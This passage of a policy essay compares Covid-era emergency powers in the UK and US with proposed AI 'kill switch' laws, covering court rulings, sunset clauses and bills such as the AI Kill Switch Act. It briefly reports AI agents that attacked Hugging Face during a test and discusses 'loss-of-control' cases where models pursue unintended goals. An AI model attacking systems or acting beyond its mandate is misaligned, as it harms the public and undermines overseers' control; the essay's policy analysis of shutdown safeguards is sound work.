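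The main problem with the Act was that officers used its police powers, which covered only people who might be infectious, against people who had simply broken lockdown. Some people in England also faced charges under the wrong regulations, either Welsh ones or ones that ministers had already repealed.

These two error rates are not directly comparable. The CPS checked every case under the Act, but checked cases under the regulations only if the defendant had pleaded not guilty. People with a good defence are more likely to contest a charge, so the error rate among all prosecutions under the regulations may have been lower. But most people who received a fixed penalty (a fine they could pay to avoid prosecution) did not contest it, and the CPS never reviewed those cases. Some of these fines in England reached £10,000.

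### Why British judges upheld the lockdown

The businessman Simon Dolan asked the High Court to rule that the 1984 Act did not authorise something as drastic as a national stay-at-home order. He also argued that the rules were disproportionate. The High Court refused on 6 July 2020, two days after ministers had revoked the first lockdown regulations. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision on 1 December. Both courts found that Parliament had meant the Act to cover a pandemic and general measures of this kind, and that it was mainly for ministers to judge what was urgent and proportionate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

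*Dolan* settled the legal question too late to affect the rules under challenge. The 2008 additions to the Act were important to the government's success. Parliament had made them with a new epidemic in mind, and their wording was broad enough to cover restrictions on the whole population. British ministers have no equivalent law for AI, so the judgment gives only limited support for using a general power against an AI model.

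### Three American measures that failed in court

US officials had more trouble. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, stopped landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. It relied on a 1944 law that lets the government make rules to stop disease spreading between states.

In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the eviction ban by six votes to three. The 1944 law gives examples of what officials can do, such as fumigating buildings and destroying infected animals. The majority thought a ban on evictions across at least 80% of the country was very different from such measures. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, said the Court should not decide the question without full argument while infections were rising.

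In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, told employers with at least 100 staff to require them to be vaccinated or to wear masks and test weekly. The rule covered about 84 million workers. A 1970 law gives OSHA the emergency power to issue temporary standards immediately if workers face a grave danger.

The Court still suspended the rule in January 2022, again by six votes to three, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*. It reasoned that people could catch Covid-19 anywhere, so the rule was a general public health measure rather than a workplace safety standard. The same day, it voted five to four to allow a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that received federal money. Congress had authorised the health secretary to set health and safety conditions for those facilities.

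The third case was about student debt. A 2003 law allows the education secretary to "waive or modify" student loan rules in a national emergency. In August 2022 the Biden administration cited it when announcing a plan to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most borrowers, or $20,000 for those who had received grants for low-income students. The plan would have cost about $430 billion. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) the Court rejected it, six to three, because the power to change a few rules did not cover creating a huge new programme of debt relief. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress writes emergency laws broadly because it cannot predict the next emergency.

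### What the rulings mean for AI orders

All three rulings reflect the idea behind the major questions doctrine, that general words in an old law may not support a major new measure, even in a real emergency. Some justices also applied the doctrine to Trump's tariffs in 2026.

Kagan's objection is strong for AI. The Congress that passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 could not have mentioned AI agents, and if courts required wording that specific, the government would have few powers it could use. But Congress has had several years to write a law on AI, and the majority's approach discourages presidents from acting as if Congress had already written one.

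The size of an order would therefore affect its chances in court. An order to cut off a few hundred accounts used to attack hospitals probably would not raise a major question. An order to withdraw a model from every American might, and an indefinite ban on all frontier models almost certainly would. The health worker ruling suggests that an order is also more likely to survive if it relies on a law closely related to the problem, such as one that sets security conditions for federally funded hospitals.

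The government would reply that national security is different. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The tariff ruling weakened that argument because it concerned foreign trade and an emergency statute, though not all of the majority relied on the doctrine. An order against agents attacking American hospitals would also have a much more immediate security purpose than a tariff.

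Even if a company had a strong case, it might win too late. The eviction ban took effect immediately and, except for a few days in summer 2021, lasted almost a year. Employers and officials needed weeks to prepare for OSHA's testing requirement and the student debt plan, which gave courts time to block both before they took effect. An order to disconnect an AI model, like the eviction ban, can take effect immediately. Commerce withdrew its June 2026 order against Anthropic before any court had ruled on it.

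British courts have no equivalent doctrine. They expect clear statutory wording when a measure interferes with fundamental rights, but not simply because it is expensive or politically important. A minister ordering a data centre to disconnect a customer would therefore face less legal risk than an American official with a similarly general power. The risk would rise if the order stopped millions of people from receiving information.

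### Do end dates and renewal votes work?

The Coronavirus Act had an unusually full set of controls. Most of it expired after two years, ministers had to report to Parliament every two months, and the Commons decided every six months whether to renew it. MPs renewed it by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal vote in October 2021.

These votes did little to remove bad provisions. The CPS had found by May 2020 that every charge it reviewed under the Act was wrong, but MPs kept the police powers behind those charges at all three renewals. Ministers dropped them for England only in late 2021. The motion covered the temporary provisions as a whole, so MPs could not reject the police powers without also rejecting provisions that supported the health service. A renewal vote on a package of AI powers would have the same weakness unless MPs could vote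 on each power separately.

The November 2020 lockdown is somewhat better evidence for sunset clauses. Its regulations expired after 28 days, and ministers had to return to the Commons with a new system of regional restrictions, which passed by 291 votes to 78. Johnson had already said he planned to go back to regional rules, so the deadline may not have changed the policy. But it prevented ministers from extending the lockdown without another decision.

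A deadline is much weaker if the official who set it can also extend it. Congress extended the CDC's eviction ban once, by a month. The CDC then extended it three more times, let it expire on 31 July 2021 and issued a narrower version three days later. Under the 1984 Act, British ministers could choose whether to put an end date in their regulations. They often did, but it was typically six to twelve months away.

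The Constitution Committee wanted emergency regulations to expire after three months unless both Houses renewed them. The Bingham Centre's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024) recommended two months, and the Inquiry agreed. The Inquiry also recommended reports to Parliament every two months and a vote within 21 days where a prior vote was impossible. In its March 2026 reply, the UK government called such safeguards useful but did not commit to them. It said parliamentary procedure would be "a matter for the governments at that time".

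Even two months would be too long for an order against an AI system that officials can examine within days. The 28-day lockdown and the 30-day limit in the Civil Contingencies Act are better guides to how long such an order should last.

### What happened in other countries?

Governments that want more discretion often argue that stronger emergency powers save lives. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022) tested this in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*. They scored constitutions on how much emergency power they gave the executive and compared the scores with deaths from natural disasters in more than 100 countries, allowing for how severe the disasters were.

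Bjørnskov and Voigt found, to their surprise, that countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power had more deaths. They thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

The finding does not prove that emergency powers cause deaths, because countries with powerful executives may also have weaker building standards or worse rescue services, and statistical controls can capture only some of these differences. Constitutions also rarely change, so researchers mostly have to compare different countries rather than the same country before and after a change. The finding is still evidence against the claim that more power produces a better response. It is also relevant to the security scenario, because earthquakes and floods leave governments only hours to act, as an AI attack might.

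In *The Bound Executive* (2021), Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed legal responses to the pandemic in more than 100 countries. They tested the theory that only the executive can act effectively in an emergency, leaving courts and legislatures with little to do. In many countries, courts, legislatures or regional governments did constrain the executive. The survey shows that such checks can operate during a crisis, but not whether they improved the response. The checks can also differ in strength, since a court that reviews one minor rule constrains the executive less than a legislature that rewrites the government's plan.

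*Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times.

Cause and effect are particularly hard to separate here. A war or an economic collapse can prompt an emergency declaration and also weaken democracy, and a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has more reason to declare an emergency. The 75% figure is also a relative increase, so it does not mean that most emergencies end in democratic decline. The finding is a reason to make emergencies hard to extend, but not to assume that a short order against an AI model would endanger democracy.

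V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy, tracked government abuses in 144 countries during the pandemic. These included measures with no time limit, restrictions on legislatures, abusive enforcement and limits on the media. *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), by Amanda Edgell, Jean Lachapelle and colleagues, used the data for 2020 and found that countries with more abuses did not have lower Covid-19 death rates.

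This is useful evidence against the idea that governments had to break democratic standards to save lives. It is not strong proof, because experts had to judge what counted as a violation, and governments that abused their powers may also have hidden deaths. It also does not cover lawful restrictions, so a country could lock down strictly, with a time limit and a vote, and have no violations in the data.

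### Did scrutiny cost lives?

The largest estimate of deaths from delay in the UK does not support blaming Parliament. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, modelling suggests that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020 if the first lockdown had begun a week earlier. The figure is uncertain because such models depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved without a lockdown. The delay arose because ministers had not decided to lock down. They could have used the 1984 Act at any point that week without a vote.

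The same was true in the autumn. On 21 September 2020, the government's scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown, nearly six weeks before Johnson announced one. The vote in November added no more than two days to the delay.

Northern Ireland is a better example of political checks slowing a response. In November 2020 ministers from the Democratic Unionist Party used a cross-community vote, a procedure meant to protect unionists and nationalists from each other, to block a two-week extension of restrictions. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer had advised keeping some restrictions. But this was a veto inside the government that let one party stop a measure most ministers might have supported. An ordinary majority vote in a legislature is less likely to cause deadlock.

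The best evidence that scrutiny may have led to deaths is the US Supreme Court's suspension of OSHA's vaccine rule, which OSHA estimated would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. OSHA made the estimate before the Omicron variant, which infected many vaccinated people, and some employers required vaccination anyway, so the real number could have been much lower, though probably not zero. People who support the ruling have to argue that keeping agencies within their powers mattered more than the lives the rule would probably have saved, or that Congress should have passed the rule itself.

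The opposing claim, that scrutiny easily catches errors, is also only partly right. The Coronavirus Act had the worst record of wrongful charges, even though Parliament had debated it. The debate was rushed and did not prevent the police from misusing the Act. The need for parliamentary approval can also create errors. In January 2022 ministers had to remake some self-isolation rules that had lapsed because, through a clerical oversight, nobody had scheduled a vote on them.

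Checks by people who knew how the rules would work seem to have been more valuable. With a day to read the draft, a prosecutor could have noticed that a rule was unclear, and a police force could have pointed out that officers could not enforce it. A day's delay would have done little harm compared with 311 wrongful charges. Later review also worked, since the CPS found errors that courts had missed, but by then some people had been convicted.

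Neither country therefore provides good evidence that a legislative vote has to delay an emergency response by more than a day or two. The evidence that a vote improves the rules is also fairly weak, unless legislators have time to read them and the power to amend them.

### How far does an AI shock resemble a pandemic?

Governments had weeks to prepare for Covid-19. British officials had a draft bill from an earlier exercise, a public health law that Parliament had updated after SARS, and doctors who could count cases. In the security scenario, they might have only an afternoon to prepare, no law written for the purpose, and no easy way to tell which incidents were part of the same attack.

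Even two days could be too long to wait for a vote if AI agents were disabling hospitals, so an order to disconnect them might have to come first. The pandemic is still a useful guide to what happens afterwards. Once the immediate danger has passed, ministers have to decide whether to extend the order, amend it or let it lapse, and they may again treat every change as urgent.

The economic scenario is more like the pandemic, because legislators would have time to debate income support and governments would have few good reasons to avoid a vote.

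Lockdown rules applied to everyone in England, so police and the public quickly found the unclear parts. An AI order might apply to just three companies, whose lawyers could ask officials within an hour what it meant. That should reduce confusion, but far fewer people would be able to spot a mistake, especially if the order were secret. Hospitals and businesses that lost access to a model might not know which order had caused it or whom to ask for an exemption.

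Governments can write much of the law before an emergency, which was the most useful part of the British preparation. They can avoid its main flaw by publishing the draft, so that hospitals, cloud companies and police can point out problems while there is time to fix them. The British government published a draft of the Civil Contingencies Bill in this way in 2003.

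## Should governments have a specific power to shut down AI systems?

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission make a developer withdraw a model. The UK and the US have no law written for this purpose, but lawmakers in both countries proposed one in 2026. The press calls such a power a "kill switch". Under the main proposals, an official would use it by ordering a company to switch off its own system, and the company would have to make sure in advance that it could.

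### Why existing powers may not be enough

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, argued for new powers in September 2025. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre warned that the government had no powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied on developers' voluntary commitments. TIME's *Preparing for an AI Emergency* reported that the centre wanted officials to have the power to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency.

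RAND's July 2025 study gives another reason to prepare early. Without agreed thresholds for an emergency response, ministers would have to decide during an attack both what counted as an emergency and how to respond.

The centre's claim is slightly too strong as a description of British law. Ministers could already use emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to demand information and disconnect a British data centre, although officials would have to finish drafting the regulations during the attack. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers give directions more simply, but it is not yet law.

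A permanent law creating a specific power could also require data centres to install equipment for isolating a customer, and to check that staff on every shift can use it, years before an emergency. Emergency regulations would come too late for this, because ministers can make them only when an emergency has begun or is about to begin.

American officials have a stronger case for a new law, because the president has no general power to make emergency rules for domestic companies.

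### Six proposals

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause for the UK cyber bill in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). He worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs signed the clause, including seven from Labour and two Conservatives. Sobel told MPs in June that Britain could not call itself sovereign while its government was unable to step in when AI caused a crisis (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled a longer version in the Lords in August.

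Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Lieu wanted the federal government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

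Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two broader American proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, as The Next Web reported that month.

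| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What they can order | Time limits and courts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's clause (UK) | AI has helped to compromise a network, with a catastrophic risk | Secretary of state | Shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them | No expiry; High Court can cancel enforcement action or award compensation | Not added to the bill |
| Clement-Jones's clause (UK) | Same | Secretary of state | Shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems | Same, apart from a drafting error | Failed in the Lords |
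| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | A "covered incident" has occurred, such as a loss of control | Homeland security secretary | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown | No expiry; appeals court can review the order afterwards | Introduced, not law |
| MONITOR Act (US) | A developer wants to release an advanced model | New Commerce Department regulator | Refusal of approval; a block on dangerous models | Model stays unreleased until approved | Not law |
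| SAFE AI Act (US) | A model is dangerous | New Commerce Department regulator | A block on the model; limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft (US) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government, if a court agrees | A block on the model | Government must first prove the risk in court | Leaked; Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it |

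### The British clauses

Under both British clauses, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise a computer network covered by the bill, and that a catastrophe was reasonably likely to follow. Large-scale disruption to essential services would count as a catastrophe. The clauses would apply whether a person or an AI agent was behind the attack, so ministers could act before anyone knew which it was.

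It is less clear whether they could act against a model that nobody had yet misused. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that, under the bill, a compromise includes anything that enables unauthorised access to a system. A model that had found a way into a water company's network might therefore count as a compromise, even if no attacker had used it.

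Both clauses would allow, but not require, later regulations to give ministers the power, so a government that disliked the idea could do nothing. A shutdown order would have no end date, and a data centre could restart only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another one. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but neither House would vote on whether to continue the shutdown.

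The clauses also offer less protection in court than they seem to. Each clause lets the High Court cancel what officials have done or award compensation, but this provision deals with enforcement powers, such as closing a building after a suspected offence. It does not clearly cover the shutdown order itself, which a company might have to challenge through ordinary judicial review. Clement-Jones's version, as UK Parliament published it in August, adds a subsection on penalties without renumbering the references that follow, so the provision on going to court refers to the wrong subsection. A minister could not correct this mistake during an attack, although Parliament could easily have done so in August.

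Clement-Jones made two useful changes. His version would cover companies that deploy AI systems widely in Britain, not just data centre operators, so it could reach a developer whose model ran on someone else's machines. It would also set a maximum prison sentence of two years for failing to make the required preparations.

### The American bill

The AI Kill Switch Act is more detailed about what happens after an order. A draft dated 13 July would allow the homeland security secretary to order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident. The secretary would act through CISA, the cybersecurity agency whose emergency directives now bind only federal agencies. The secretary would also have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

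The developer would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would check this by audit or inspection. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents that happen within structured testing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, though officials could argue that the attack itself happened outside it. The bill also applies only to companies that make the technology available to others, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that an unreleased model was involved. A company must also have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a powerful new model and few customers would be exempt, unless the secretary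 had already changed the definition, which the bill allows once a year.

For companies that do meet the definition, the trigger is very broad. It includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill sets no minimum level of harm, so a customer service agent that began offering unauthorised refunds could arguably qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown over refunds, but officials would have a reason to open a case against almost any large developer.

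Developers would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Officials would therefore probably hear from the victims first.

The other American proposals would deal with more of the risk before release. Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, so in an emergency they might already know how to stop a model and who depended on it. But even if Congress passed the draft in December 2026, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028.

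### What makes a shutdown order work

A shutdown order has to reach someone who can carry it out, and after the attack on Hugging Face it took about nine days to identify them. Officials would therefore probably need the information power that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has proposed before they could use a shutdown power.

The company also needs a tested way to stop the system. This is fairly simple for a model in a data centre, because the operator can disconnect users or, in an extreme case, close the site, as NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* explains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Stopping a copy on somebody's own computer is harder.

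An attacker might also want to control a shutdown system. According to Ayes and Noes, an MP said in the June debate on the cyber bill that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. That is a good argument for sending an order to the company's own staff, who can check that it is genuine, instead of giving a government department a remote switch. The British clauses would require secure channels for such orders.

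Finally, users need a fallback. A hospital that relies on a model to manage its records might switch to an older version or a competitor's model, or go back to paper. The American bill tells officials to consider requiring developers to be able to move such work to a backup system or an earlier version. But an earlier version might have the same flaw, and a competitor might not have enough spare computing power to serve everyone at once.

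A whole data centre would be much harder to replace. In the same Commons debate, Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". This is why an attack on one would matter, but it is also a reason to keep one open if staff can isolate the machines causing the harm.

### Would a shutdown stop the harm?

The UK government rejected the idea of a specific power to shut down AI systems in September 2026. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said cutting off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the US.

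A shutdown power could be useful for limited problems, even though Britain can't make itself safe from AI by switching it off at home. If agents were running in a data centre near London, they would stop when the operator disconnected their machines, whatever happened elsewhere. If a foreign model was malfunctioning in British hospitals, patients would be safer once the hospitals stopped using it, even if customers in other countries kept using it.

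The government seems to accept this reasoning elsewhere in the same bill. In August it proposed letting ministers stop essential services from using a risky supplier's products, even though the supplier could still sell those products abroad.

In September, ministers also declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but they were "exploring" narrower measures, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. By October they had chosen a power to investigate incidents involving AI agents.

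An order to a developer would not affect copies of its model that people had already downloaded. But a large attack needs a lot of computing power, which attackers often rent. The British clauses would let ministers act against a data centre regardless of who made the model running there. The American bill mainly covers companies that sell access to their models, so it would be less useful against a downloaded copy. Neither approach would stop agents running on hijacked home computers or on servers in a country that refused to help.

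In ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the peers' proposal but said that Britain's dependence on foreign technology already gave other countries a kill switch over British services. Boost has an interest in saying this, because he would like ministers to buy from British companies like his. But the US order that took Fable 5 offline in June supports his point, and a British shutdown power would not solve this problem.

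### Could governments misuse the power?

Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, warns that governments may use emergency powers before there is an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act guards against this by requiring the secretary to determine that an incident has occurred before using the power.

But under the American bill, officials might have to wait for an attack to begin, even if they knew that criminals had prepared a model to attack water companies the next morning. The bill lists milder measures for a "credible risk", such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities, but officials would only have to consider requiring developers to be able to carry them out. A law could let officials suspend a few accounts on good evidence of a threat, and reserve a full shutdown for an attack that has started.

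Refusing to create a shutdown power would not solve Frazier's problem either. US officials used export law to act against Fable 5 because of what people might do with it. A new statute with careful safeguards would prevent a repeat only if it required officials to use it instead of the older laws. Neither the British clauses nor the AI Kill Switch Act has such a rule, so officials could choose whichever power had the weakest checks.

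Critics also say that the triggers are vague. Lawmakers could use numbers instead. One definition in the American bill covers unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A judge could check those figures months later, but an official could not easily calculate the economic damage on the first night. The British wording, a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption, is easier to apply during an emergency but leaves more to the minister's judgement. A law could reduce the problem by listing a few clear cases, such as AI agents disabling several hospitals, and requiring a judge's approval for anything else.

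A government might also use the power to punish a company it disliked. In August 2026, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. That dispute involved only the government's own purchases, and a shutdown order could do far more damage. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a cabinet secretary would make the decision and would have to consult two other officials. The consultation adds little independence, because the president can dismiss all three.

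Supporters can fairly reply that officials can already single out one company, as they did in June, and that a published standard would at least give courts something to test such decisions against.

Businesses worry that they could lose a model they depend on through no fault of their own. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about the American bill. The bill allows officials to cut off the accounts causing the harm and leave everyone else connected. This works if investigators can identify those accounts, but not if the model is behaving dangerously for all its users.

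### Should a court approve the order first?

Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model. Safety advocates thought the draft too weak. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order would take effect before any court reviewed it. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order, so the model could be offline for a week without the developer getting an answer. The developer could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.

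A judge could approve a shutdown order in advance, even overnight, but with only an hour to read secret technical evidence and nobody there to challenge it, the judge would probably trust the government. A hearing a few days later would be more useful, because the company could bring its own experts. The law could let an order take effect immediately but lapse unless a judge confirmed it within about three days, so the company would get a hearing without having to sue.

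The kind of review matters too, because in ordinary judicial review a court can uphold a lawful decision that it thinks unwise. Clement-Jones proposed a fuller appeal for companies fined for disobeying the bill's national security directions. A tribunal could have replaced the minister's decision with its own. If the tribunal excluded the company from secret hearings, a specially appointed representative could have spoken for it. That procedure would suit AI shutdowns, because the main dispute may be about how dangerous a model is. Clement-Jones allowed 28 days for bringing an appeal, though a company whose main product was offline would presumably file sooner.

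### Expiry, reasons and compensation

The AI Kill Switch Act and the British clauses would all let a shutdown continue indefinitely. The pandemic showed that a deadline can at least force ministers to make a new decision, provided they cannot extend it alone. Supporters of indefinite shutdowns could say that a dangerous model does not become safe on a fixed date, and that attackers could wait for the order to expire. But officials could renew an order if they still had evidence of danger.

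The details of an expiry rule can also undermine it. The UK government's amendments on risky suppliers would let ministers make urgent regulations that bring new companies under the power. Those regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting longer recesses, unless both Houses approved them. But anything ministers had done under the regulations would remain valid, so a direction could outlast the rule that allowed it. To avoid this, a law on AI shutdowns would need to make the shutdown order itself expire.

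The proposals also differ on how much the public would learn. The British clauses would require ministers to give Parliament their reasons within seven days, with no exception for secrets. That could be dangerous if the reasons described an unfixed flaw. The government's supplier amendments would require a public notice summarising the reasons, but ministers could leave out anything that would endanger national security or unreasonably harm a company's commercial interests. The American bill would require a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

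Users need some of this information sooner than Parliament or Congress does. A hospital has to know which system is off, for roughly how long, and whom to ask for an exemption. Officials could usually publish that much immediately and describe the flaw after the developer had repaired it.

The American bill has no provision on compensation. Under the British clauses, the High Court could order it in some cases. If governments always paid, a developer could receive public money after its own carelessness had caused the emergency. Without any compensation, however, officials would have less reason to keep an order narrow, and blameless customers would bear much of the cost. A fairer rule might be to compensate data centres and customers who had done nothing wrong, and the developer only if a court found the order unjustified. This could still be expensive when a popular model goes offline,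 so the law would probably need to cap payments.

### Regular drills

The British clauses would make data centres practise receiving and carrying out a shutdown order, and Clement-Jones's version would extend this requirement to AI companies. The American bill would require large developers to be able to stop their models but does not mention exercises. It would excuse a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a developer whose off switch failed during an attack might pay no fine.

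Drills would interrupt services and cost money, especially for smaller data centres. They would also show which hospitals and payment systems could not manage without a particular model. Ministers and the developer may not know this today. Companies can agree to take part without a new law, so governments could start holding drills while legislators still debate who should be able to order a real shutdown.
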